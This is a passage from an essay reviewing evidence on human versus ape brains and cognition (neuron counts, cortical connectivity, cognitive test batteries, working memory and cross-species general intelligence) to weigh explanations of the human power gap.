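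On this view, humans have the most cortical neurons because they have the largest brain among primates, the mammals that pack neurons most compactly. This would not have required a new brain design. Herculano-Houzel told Neuroscience News that "our brain is basically a primate brain."

Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead of weighing brains because a heavier brain can have fewer neurons in its cortex. She and her colleagues counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kg and had 257 billion neurons, both about three times the human figures, but 97.5% of the neurons were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number and fewer than the chimpanzee's. A milligram of grey matter, the part of the cortex that contains the neurons' cell bodies, had about 3,700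 neurons in the elephant and 21,000 in humans.

So neither a heavy brain nor a high total neuron count is enough. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum as the best guide to cognitive ability. By that measure the elephant, with 256 billion, would be far ahead of humans, with about 85 billion. Only the cortical count puts humans first. There is a plausible reason to exclude the elephant's cerebellum, since its extra neurons may control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. But the cortical count is weaker evidence if its supporters chose it after seeing that it gave the expected ranking.

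An older measure compares an animal's brain weight with the weight expected for its body size. Humans look exceptional by this measure, but it also ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reject it for that reason.

The human and chimpanzee counts don't fit the primate rule well. With 2.2 times as many neurons, the human cortex should be about 2.4 times as heavy as the chimpanzee's. But the cortex, including the white matter beneath it, makes up about four-fifths of the human brain, or roughly 1,150 g. Even if a chimpanzee's 390 g brain were all cortex, the human cortex would be 2.9 times as heavy. Pittella similarly reports that scaling rules predict 24 billion cortical neurons in humans, more than the average in any of the four studies. Because only one chimpanzee was counted, the mismatch could come from errors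 in the counts. If it is real, humans have more tissue for each cortical neuron than the rule predicts, which would leave room for more connections.

### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

The human brain may therefore differ in organisation as well as size. The oldest version of this idea concerns the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and abstract thought. Walløe and colleagues report older figures that give it 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Since the human brain is 3.5 times as large, those shares would make the human prefrontal cortex about six times as large as the chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky used this sixfold ratio, but it depends on the disputed claim that the shares differ. If they are the same, the ratio is only 3.5.

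Herculano-Houzel's group found that the prefrontal region had the same proportion of neurons and the same relative volume in humans as in other primates, according to Neuroscience News.

By contrast, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) studies have found the greatest human expansion in frontal areas. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* matched the cortical surfaces of 30 humans and 29 chimpanzees. Two frontal areas were about four times as large in humans, while areas that control movement or receive touch were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution* compared volumes and found the greatest expansion in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area just above the eyes, after allowing for the overall difference in brain size.

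These results can be reconciled, because the size of the difference depends partly on which areas the prefrontal cortex is compared with. In the surface comparison, areas outside the frontal lobe were also much larger in humans. Part of the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the head, was 3.7 times as large, and parts of the temporal lobe, at the side, were about three times as large. *A Brain for Speech* describes a similar pattern in primates in general: the prefrontal cortex grows together with the higher-order parietal and temporal areas, while the areas for sensation and movement change less. The human prefrontal cortex therefore looks strikingly enlarged when compared with motor cortex, but much less so when compared with the rest of the association cortex, the areas that combine information from several senses. The result also depends on where one draws the border of the prefrontal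 cortex, and on how software matches points in a chimpanzee's brain to points in a human's.

### Connections between distant areas

*Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) matches the brains by their connections rather than their shape. The study used diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water in tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can infer the routes of large fibre bundles, or tracts. The team mapped 18 tracts that humans, chimpanzees and macaque monkeys share, then gave each point on the cortex a profile of 18 numbers showing how strongly it connects to each tract.

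For each point in the human brain, researchers searched the whole chimpanzee cortex for the point with the most similar connection profile. If the best match was poor, no part of the chimpanzee cortex was connected like that human point. They measured the difference between profiles using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical profiles and grows as they become less alike. This method can recognise an area that has only moved or grown, because its profile will still have a match.

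The poorest matches were mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes. The largest difference was in the middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain, where a tract called the arcuate fascicle reaches much further in humans. This tract is important for language on the left side, but it extends further on both sides, so language probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Another difference was in the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which people use when thinking about what others believe. One frontal area also differed, with much stronger links to the parietal lobe in humans. Because the poorest matches were mainly outside the frontal lobe, Bryant and colleagues reject the prefrontal cortex as the main source of human uniqueness.

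Ardesch and colleagues reached a compatible result in 2019, in *Evolutionary expansion of connectivity between multimodal association areas in the human brain*. They compared the brain networks of 57 humans and 20 chimpanzees, treating brain areas as nodes and the tracts between them as links. Links between association areas were more central in the human network, meaning that more of the routes between other areas ran through them. Links found only in humans mostly joined temporal, parietal and lower frontal areas, and some belonged to tracts important for language.

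Both studies infer fibres from the movement of water and can miss weak connections. The 2025 study, which covered 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques, also used coarser scans for chimpanzees than for humans. The smallest unit of the image was a cube 1.25 mm across in the human scans and 1.8 mm across in the chimpanzee scans. The chimpanzee units were therefore three times the volume, and the chimpanzee brain is less than a third of the size, so it contained only about a tenth as many units. Some connections that seem absent in chimpanzees might show up in better scans. All the chimpanzees were female, and the tracing depended on landmarks that the team placed in each species' brain. The macaque scans, taken after death, were much finer and also lacked the long temporal extension of the arcuate fascicle. This makes it less likely that poor resolution created the whole pattern, although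 a finding in macaques doesn't establish which connections chimpanzees have.

New connections may come from rearranging old brain areas. *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* examined a human prefrontal area involved in metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thoughts. No single macaque area matched its connections, but two macaque areas combined did. The macaque and human lineages separated about 25 million years ago, so the change may well have happened before humans and chimpanzees split.

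### Longer branches, more spines, slower growth

*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a review by the biologist Madeline Lancaster, reports that human cortical neurons also have longer and more branched dendrites, the extensions that receive signals, than chimpanzee neurons in every area examined. They have about four times as many spines. Lancaster combined this with a doubling of the number of neurons to estimate that the human cortex has about 14 trillion more synapses, the contacts between neurons, than the chimpanzee cortex. The difference would be that large if human neurons had about 1,000 spines each and chimpanzee neurons 250, which would give humans about eight times as many synapses.

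The eightfold ratio, the most striking number in the comparison, is the product of two uncertain numbers. Researchers measure spines on a small sample of neurons, and the result depends on which neurons they sample. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* used a stain that picks out individual cells in four areas of the chimpanzee cortex. Neurons in the prefrontal area had more complex branches than those in the other areas. Humans and macaques show the same pattern, so it seems to have existed before humans evolved and become more pronounced in them.

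No one has established that humans have a type of neuron that other animals lack. Von Economo neurons, which are large and spindle-shaped, once seemed to be one, but researchers later found them in other mammals. Rosehip neurons are a more recent candidate, but researchers have so far compared them only with mouse neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* covers work that found the same cortical layers, with the same proportions of cell types, in humans and other great apes. Even the areas most closely associated with language, Broca's and Wernicke's, have counterparts in other primates. The layout of the brain differs in a few ways. For example, Pittella cites scans of 91 humans and 78 chimpanzees that showed a slight twist between the two halves of the brain in humans but not in chimpanzees.

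Human neurons also take a long time to mature. Libé-Philippot (2025), in *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, reports that synapses form over about 5 to 10 years in humans, months in macaques and weeks in mice. The cells themselves partly set this slow pace. When researchers transplanted human, chimpanzee and mouse neurons into mouse brains, the neurons matured at their own species' pace. Silencing two human-specific copies of the gene SRGAP2 in transplanted human neurons made them mature much faster. After 18 months, these neurons had as many synapses, for their size, as neurons in children aged 5 to 10.

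The contrast with macaques probably exaggerates the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because apes also grow up slowly. A newborn human's brain is about 30% of its adult size, and a newborn chimpanzee's is 41%, according to Walløe and colleagues. A larger share of the human brain's growth therefore happens while the child can watch and listen to other people. This would support explanation C, in which human power comes from accumulated knowledge, because children have a lot to learn. But a longer period of learning would also help a child who had to work everything out alone.

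### Which differences affect thinking, and are they modest?

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Humans have more cortical neurons, more spines and a longer arcuate fascicle than chimpanzees, and they can do things chimpanzees cannot, but comparing two species can't show which difference explains those abilities. Comparing more species helps somewhat with neuron counts. Octopuses, which solve problems well, have about 500 million neurons, the most of any invertebrate, and the crows and parrots that use tools have forebrains densely packed with neurons. There are far fewer species to compare for spines and tracts.

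Some findings link these features to thinking within one species. Among humans, intelligence correlates with the thickness of the upper cortical layers and the shape of neurons. Brain scans show which tasks activate the areas that Bryant and colleagues highlighted, and injuries to the right temporal lobe impair some kinds of social understanding. This evidence shows what the areas do in people, but not what the extra connections add. The mouse experiments with SRGAP2C come closest to showing cause, because adding the gene changed both connections and learning.

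Variation among people is a problem for any explanation based on neuron counts alone. In a stereological study of 94 Danes without brain disease, cortical neuron counts ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion, a ratio of 2.2, which is also the ratio between the average human and the chimpanzee in the table. Measurement error may account for some of the spread, but nobody supposes that the Danes with the highest counts exceeded those with the lowest in ability by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. A defender of explanation A, on which returns to individual ability are steep, could reply that a brain with fewer neurons may have more connections per neuron, or that a shared language and education hide differences in raw ability. The first reply implies that neuron count is not the crucial input, and the second implies that culture accounts for much of what people can do.

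It is fair to describe the difference in the brains' general layout as modest, as in premise 2, because the layers, cell types and major areas are largely the same. A doubling of cortical neurons is also fairly modest, given how much people vary. But an eightfold increase in connections is not modest, if that estimate is right, and neither is the extension of a major tract into an area that it hardly reaches in chimpanzees.

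The choice of brain measure also changes the calculated returns. With humans 32,000 times as numerous as chimpanzees, the elasticity of population is about 15 if the input is cortical neurons (a human-to-chimpanzee ratio of 2), 8 if it is brain weight (3.6) and 5 if it is synapses (8). Yudkowsky's more cautious claim also depends on this choice. If humans get six times the real-world return from four times the cortex, the elasticity is 1.3 for cortex but only 0.9 for synapses, so returns would be increasing for cortex and diminishing for synapses.

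## How much better do individual humans do on the same tests?

Counting neurons and synapses gives only indirect evidence about ability. Giving humans and apes the same problems tests it more directly. Explanation A holds that human brains are better at every kind of thinking, so it predicts that humans will do much better on every problem. Psychologists have found that the human advantage varies from problem to problem.

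### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The best-known comparison is Herrmann, Call and colleagues' *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They put together 16 tasks, the Primate Cognition Test Battery, and gave them to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were two and a half years old, came from a German city and had been talking for about a year. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. In most tasks, an experimenter sat behind a clear panel or mesh, hid a reward, and let the child or ape point to a hiding place.

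| Scale | What the participant had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember where rewards are | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| | Follow a reward moved out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| | Follow a cup on a turning tray | 55% | 56% | 46% |
| | Follow a cup that swaps places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Quantities | Pick the larger amount | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| | Pick the larger amount after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
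| Causality | Find a reward by its rattle | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| | Find a reward by the bump it makes | 83% | 68% | 64% |
| | Rake in a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| | Choose the tool that will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | Use a person's cues to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| | Show a person where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |
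| | Adjust gestures to a person's attention | 59% | 34% | 26% |
| Theory of mind | Follow a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| | Work out what a person was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

On the first three scales, which cover the physical world, children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% and orangutans averaged 59%. On the three social scales, children averaged 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%.

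Herrmann and colleagues read this as support for their cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and understanding their minds. On this view, these skills appear early and let a child absorb what the group already knows. Abilities such as arithmetic come later, largely through that learning, so a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of them. The rival general intelligence hypothesis, which is close to explanation A, is that a larger brain improves memory, learning and inference of every kind. If that were right, children should have led by a similar margin on physical and social problems, but they did not.

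But the averages depend heavily on two of the sixteen tasks. One is raking in the reward with a stick, a single trial that most chimpanzees passed and most children failed. Children did better on the other three causal tasks. Without the stick task, the causality scores would be 80% for children and 63% for chimpanzees, and children would lead 73% to 67% on physical problems instead of tying. The other is social learning, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead would shrink from 38 points to 20.

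Guessing also makes some differences look smaller than they are. The rattle task had two cups, so a participant who understood nothing would still be right about half the time. If we correct for this, the children knew the answer on about 70% of the trials and the chimpanzees on about 22%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the children did better on most of the causal tasks. They allowed that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, and that other people's goals and beliefs are one kind of hidden cause.

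### Toddlers, testers and monkeys

Herrmann and colleagues tested two-and-a-half-year-olds because writing, number symbols and schooling had hardly influenced them yet. But that meant comparing toddlers with mainly adult apes, which makes the tie on physical problems less informative than it looks. A newborn would fail every task and a healthy adult would presumably pass nearly all of them, so human scores must equal the chimpanzees' at some age in between. More interestingly, the social scores are already far apart at the age when the physical scores match.

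The testers were all human, which may explain part of that social difference. Herrmann and colleagues replied that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, using a human partner instead of another ape had made no significant difference. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and boldness did not correlate with social scores in any of the three species.

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, object more to the content of such tasks than to who runs them. Wild apes rarely inform one another about outside events, and they compete for food, so an ape has no reason to expect a person to point helpfully at hidden food. Apes with a lot of intense human contact do follow pointing. The sanctuary apes had human carers and rich surroundings, but not the upbringing of a child whose parents talk to it all day. This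 probably explains some of the difference in scores. Herrmann and colleagues noted that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Since dogs are no closer than chimpanzees to building a civilisation, a high social score must partly measure how well an animal is attuned to people.

The most damaging evidence against the battery came from monkeys. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's. The chimpanzees did significantly better than the macaques only on space and causality, and better than the baboons only on causality. Even the lead on causality came mainly from the task that required a stick, which no monkey used. The monkeys outscored the children on some tasks, such as following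 a person's gaze (macaques, 57% of trials) and tracking cups that swapped places (baboons, 73%).

The individual figures are rough because so few animals were tested, especially baboons. But *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) found something similar with eight hand-raised ravens. The test battery was adapted for beaks and left out the stick task. The ravens performed much like adult apes on every scale except space, though they had the advantage, which the apes lacked, of being tested by the two people who had raised them.

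These results could mean that apes, monkeys and ravens have similar abilities and that only humans developed greater ones. Schmitt and colleagues thought their data fitted a burst of social evolution in the human line, but they also warned that the social tasks may be too hard for any other animal and the physical ones too easy. Social learning looks too hard, since orangutans and baboons each scored 7% and macaques scored zero. Because ravens, baboons and chimpanzees score about the same on these tests, the tests are too coarse to establish that a child and a chimpanzee reason equally well about objects.

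### Memory for numerals

A chimpanzee appeared to beat human adults outright on one task. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. To test memory, they then showed five numerals in random places and soon covered them with white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Random guessing succeeds once in 120 tries on average.

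The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and 210 was too short to move the eyes around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, did not. At 210 milliseconds he was right on about 79% of trials, and none of the students scored nearly as high. However, the comparison involved only one exceptional animal. Ayumu's mother, Ai, the best of the three adult chimpanzees, scored below the human average.

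The students had also practised much less than Ayumu. Each did one session of 50 trials, while Ayumu did ten such sessions after long training on earlier versions. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. Matsuzawa has since reported chimpanzees recalling eight numerals about 80% of the time, so practised humans might not match the best chimpanzees on every version. But these experiments don't show that chimpanzees in general have better memories than people.

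Other estimates of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, put chimpanzees below adult humans. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, which is about the level of a four- or five-year-old child. They compare this with the traditional human figure of seven, give or take two, though that figure depends partly on mental strategies for remembering. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, whom they cite, argues that people can keep only about four items in the focus of attention.

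The chimpanzee figure may also be too low. In *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction*, 13 zoo chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which they had already tried. The best remembered at least four choices, and one young animal remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. Christoph Voelter, one of the researchers, put the chimpanzees' performance close to that of seven-year-old children. So an adult human probably has a larger working memory than a chimpanzee, by a factor of about two to four on the lowest estimate for chimpanzees and possibly by much less.

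### Relations between relations

The strongest claim that individual humans think differently from apes is about abstract relations. Many animals can learn that one object is larger than another, or that two objects match. It is harder to see that two relations match when the objects don't. To complete "duck is to duckling as tiger is to ...", a person has to ignore how the duckling looks and notice that it is the duck's young.

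Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that only humans do this systematically. They compare the human ability to that of a physical symbol system, which manipulates symbols by rules that apply regardless of what the symbols stand for. A person who has learned what "cause" or "parent" means can apply it to cases that look nothing alike. They argue that other animals respond to relations they can perceive but do not reinterpret them in terms of abstract roles, unseen causes or other minds. They believe this difference affects nearly every area of thought and is too deep for language or culture alone to explain. If they are right, it would be an example of explanation B, the view that one new mental capacity produced the power gap.

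Animals have passed some tests of this kind. In one common version, an animal sees a sample of identical items, such as two circles, and must choose another display of identical items over a mixed one. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, trained five capuchin monkeys on such problems and reported the first success by a monkey from the Americas. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* describes this kind of evidence as hard to interpret, because the animals need a great deal of training and identical items look more uniform than mixed ones. An animal could therefore match displays by how varied they look, without understanding the relation.

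According to the same source, preschool children often answer "duckling" to the tiger question. Humans therefore develop this kind of reasoning fairly late, after years of hearing people use relational words. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, agreed with Penn and colleagues that animals fail at these problems but asked whether humans succeed because they use external symbols, such as words. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might do better if researchers gave them the experiences that lead children to relational thought. Neither disputes that adult humans can do far more, but both question whether the difference lies in the brain a person is born with.

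### What trained apes can do

The closest test of Wasserman's suggestion comes from apes raised with symbols. The most accomplished was Kanzi, a bonobo who lived in the United States from 1980 to 2025. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Bonobos Play Pretend?*, he understood spoken English, followed complex instructions without prior training, and combined symbols on a keyboard to describe new objects.

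This is impressive, but it came from a lifetime in human company, and a child soon goes much further. The chimpanzees who learned numerals show a similar limit. Ai was using numerals by 1985, and the others began learning the sequence from 1 to 9 in 2004. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that they had moved on to two-digit numbers but had difficulty ordering five numerals, such as 5, 8, 12, 14 and 19, even when the numerals stayed in view. A child who grasps how counting works can continue past any number she has practised. These results don't test Yudkowsky's guess that chimpanzees could not represent thirty-seven, but the guess looks reasonable.

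Apes raised by humans therefore do much more than apes in the wild, but still far less than an ordinary human adult. Bräuer and colleagues caution that such training measures how flexibly an ape can learn unnatural skills, and may miss what apes do best. This matters for judging ape minds as a whole, but less for explaining why apes don't build cities, since most of the skills involved are unnatural for humans too and each generation has to learn them.

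### Weighing evidence and playing pretend

Recent experiments suggest that individual apes reason better than many psychologists expected. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues hid food in one of several places, gave chimpanzees a clue and let them choose. They then gave another clue and let the chimpanzees choose again. Seeing the food counted as strong evidence, and hearing it rattle counted as weak evidence. The chimpanzees mostly kept their first choice when the new clue was weaker and switched when it was stronger.

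Chimpanzees also changed their choices when new evidence undermined an earlier clue. In *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary of the research, 22 chimpanzees first chose a container because it rattled. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched containers more often after seeing the stone. Nothing had pointed directly to the other container, so simply following the latest sign of food cannot explain the switch.

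This is evidence against the view that apes never reason about unseen causes, although prior experience with rattling containers may have made the inference easier. Some of the animals came from Ngamba Island in Uganda, one of the sanctuaries where Herrmann and colleagues had tested the chimpanzees that scored only 61% on the rattle task. An ape's score on one version of a problem is a poor guide to how well it can do on another. A newer experiment in the same summary found that chimpanzees also took account of whether a competitor had seen evidence, but that result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043).

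Schleihauf still thinks humans go further by sharpening their beliefs in discussion. "We give and ask for reasons," she said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. If she is right, the best human reasoning is partly a group activity, and tests of individual apes or people can't fully measure it.

The other prominent result came from Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one of them. When they asked where the juice was, Kanzi chose the cup that still held pretend juice 68% of the time. With an imaginary grape, he chose correctly 68.9% of the time. When offered real juice or pretend juice, he took the real juice on 77.8% of trials, so he was not simply mistaking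 empty cups for full ones.

Daniel Povinelli, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, was not convinced. He said in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* that Kanzi might only have noticed which cup the researcher had left alone. Having Kanzi choose between real and pretend juice does not rule this out, because that tests whether he mistook the pretend juice for real. The psychologist Paul Harris said in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that even if Kanzi did follow someone else's pretence, this is not comparable to what two-year-olds do, since they routinely invent their own. The result also comes from a single ape with an extraordinary upbringing.

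### The problem of culture

Adults who take a reasoning test have spent decades absorbing words, number systems, diagrams and ways of arguing that other people invented, so their scores reflect this inheritance as well as their brains. Culture can change even basic skills. Herrmann and colleagues cite evidence that young children prefer to track positions in space much as apes do, while older children follow the customs of their own culture. Testing toddlers reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a child of two and a half has already been using language for a year.

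Measuring what a human brain can do without culture would require raising a child without language, teaching or example, which would be unethical. The rare cases of children who suffered such isolation can't show the effect of lacking culture alone, because these children also lacked the care and companionship that any young ape needs to develop normally.

Researchers can do the reverse and give an ape a human upbringing. Kanzi, a bonobo, had more exposure to culture than any wild ape but did not come to think like an adult human, which suggests that exposure is not enough. A human child brings something to the same upbringing that makes a large difference. It could be better general learning, a specific capacity for relations or language, or a stronger tendency to attend to people and copy them.

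### Ability or inherited knowledge?

Explanation A, in its simplest form, fits these results poorly. Children of two and a half already have much larger brains than adult chimpanzees, yet they don't outperform them on every kind of problem. In working memory, practice and the choice of task can remove much of the apparent difference between the species. A defender of A can fairly answer that a toddler's brain is unfinished and that the tests are too coarse to detect real differences. This would explain the poor fit, but it isn't evidence for A, because the adult scores that would show a wide lead also include the effects of culture.

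The results give more support to explanation C, cumulative culture. It requires humans to be unusually good at learning from one another, and the widest difference on the tests was in social learning, where children scored 86% and chimpanzees 10%. This difference appears before children could have learned much from others. But according to C, ordinary improvements in old abilities were enough, and a ratio of more than eight to one does not look ordinary. The ratio may be an artefact of using three trials with human demonstrators, or it may mean that something closer to explanation B started the process.

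The test scores can't be turned into a measure of returns either. If population is the output and test scores are the input, the elasticity is about 5 using social learning and about 14 using the whole social score. It is undefined using the physical score, because the two species tied and the formula divides by the logarithm of 1, which is zero. The percentage of correct answers also depends on how hard the tester made the questions, so twice the score does not mean twice the ability. Showing steep returns to individual intelligence would require a measure of intelligence on which humans and chimpanzees differ by a known amount, which this battery does not provide.

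## Do primates differ in one general intelligence?

Comparing many species might provide the measure of intelligence that tests of toddlers and chimpanzees did not. If species that are good at one kind of problem are also good at most others, intelligence could be a single quantity that humans have more of than apes do. Explanation A, that human brains are better at every kind of thinking, requires such a quantity. The idea of a core of general intelligence requires both the quantity and a compact mechanism that produces it.

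### Extracting a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman summarised this pattern with a general factor, or g. Each person gets one score, chosen so that the scores account for as much of the variation across all the tests as possible. In humans, g usually accounts for about 40% of the variation according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013), or about half according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024).

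The same calculation can be done across species. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food. They added published reports of tactical deception, in which one animal misleads another. The table shows how strongly the report counts for these five behaviours correlate across species, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

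| | Extracting food | Innovation | Social learning | Deception | Tool use | Row total | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting food | 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 3.56 | 0.86 |
| Innovation | 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 3.22 | 0.78 |
| Social learning | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 3.46 | 0.84 |
| Deception | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.58 | 3.17 | 0.77 |
| Tool use | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1 | 3.57 | 0.87 |

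A measure's loading is its correlation with the general factor. Dividing the measure's row total by the square root of the sum of all the row totals gives an estimate of its loading. The row totals sum to 16.98, so the estimate for tool use is 3.57 / √16.98, or 0.87. The average of the five squared loadings is the share of the variation that the factor explains, here 68%. Reader and colleagues used principal component analysis and got 0.88 for tool use and 65% overall. The small differences are probably because the correlations and the published factor come from slightly different sets of species.

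Part of any such percentage is automatic. If k measures have an average correlation of r, then

share explained ≈ (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five measures and an average correlation of 0.60, this gives 68% again. But five unrelated measures would still give 20%, because the factor always accounts for at least as much variation as a single measure. Chance correlations in small samples push the figure higher. Careful researchers therefore check whether randomly shuffled scores produce an equally strong factor.

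### Species and individuals

A general factor among species does not imply one among individuals, or vice versa. Suppose memory and self-control are uncorrelated among capuchins and among macaques. If capuchins are better on average at both, the two abilities will still be correlated when we compare species. Conversely, the two abilities could be correlated among individuals of each species even if capuchins were better on average at one and macaques at the other.

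The power gap is a difference between species, so comparisons of species bear on it most directly. Comparisons of individuals within a species help interpret those differences. If abilities that correlate across species also correlate within a species, they may share a cause in the brain. Otherwise, evolution may have improved several separate abilities in the same species.

### Do species differ along one dimension?

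Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, combined laboratory results for 24 genera, or groups of closely related species, on nine types of task. Genera that did well on one type tended to do well on the rest. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, report that a single factor explained about 85% of the variance. But Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, treat the 85% as how often the general scores correctly predicted which of two genera would do better on a task. This would be less impressive, since guessing is right half the time.

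In *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability* (2007), Deaner and colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted these general scores. Overall brain size predicted them best, ahead of the encephalization quotient, which measures brain size relative to body size and ranks capuchins above great apes. The size of most of the cortex predicted the scores about as well as the size of the whole brain, and the finding surprised the researchers, according to Grand Valley State University, where Deaner worked.

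Reader and colleagues used published reports of behaviour, which avoids laboratory tasks that suit some species better than others but brings other biases. According to Lefebvre, chimpanzees account for 60% of reported innovations, but they have also been studied a great deal. Reader and colleagues therefore used the number of articles published on each species to estimate how many reports to expect, and analysed how far the actual number was above or below that. They also removed most reports that counted towards two measures, such as a newly invented use of a tool. The factor remained when they left out great apes, whose behaviour observers may be more willing to call clever.

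Another problem is that species with shared ancestry are not independent evidence. Two macaque species, for example, may both use tools because they inherited the tendency from one ancestor. Reader and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the differences that arose after related lineages split. The factor accounted for 65% of the variation across 62 species before this correction and 53% after it. It accounted for 75% when they pooled the data by genus to reduce errors in little-studied species, without correcting for ancestry.

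The general scores also explained some of the variation in how species did in Deaner's laboratory comparison, but only 36%, or 23% after correcting for ancestry. For the size of the neocortex, which is most of the cortex, the figures were 55% and 19%. Brain size therefore seems to matter, but much of its apparent effect comes from comparing families of species that differ in many other ways. Lefebvre concluded that a large brain may be necessary but not sufficient for innovation, tool use and social learning.

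The largest direct experiment measured only self-control. In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals of 36 species, including birds, on two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in container A, then watched a person move it to container B and had to avoid returning to A. In the other, it had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food instead of reaching straight for it. Among species that did both tasks, scores on the two correlated at 0.53 after correction for ancestry.

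In the manuscript accepted for publication, brain volume explained 55–68% of the variation among primate species in performance on two simple tasks, while brain volume relative to body size explained only 18–30%. A varied diet was an even stronger predictor when MacLean and colleagues considered it together with brain volume, and the size of a species' social groups had no clear effect. The results fit Deaner's, but two tasks this simple cannot establish a general ability.

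The link with brain size is also weaker outside the primates. The Asian elephant had the largest brain of any species tested and the lowest score on the container task. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalysed that task and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, the birds matched great apes despite having much smaller brains. The cylinder task may also be fairly undemanding, because it tests whether an animal can stop an unhelpful movement. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes this from true self-control, which means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

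Amici and colleagues found a much weaker general factor. They analysed how 99 animals from seven species performed on 17 tasks covering impulse control, memory, tracking moved food and choosing which cloth or string would bring food closer. Differences between species that held across all the tasks accounted for 17% of the variance. Differences specific to one kind of task accounted for another 17%, so a species' general ability leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained.

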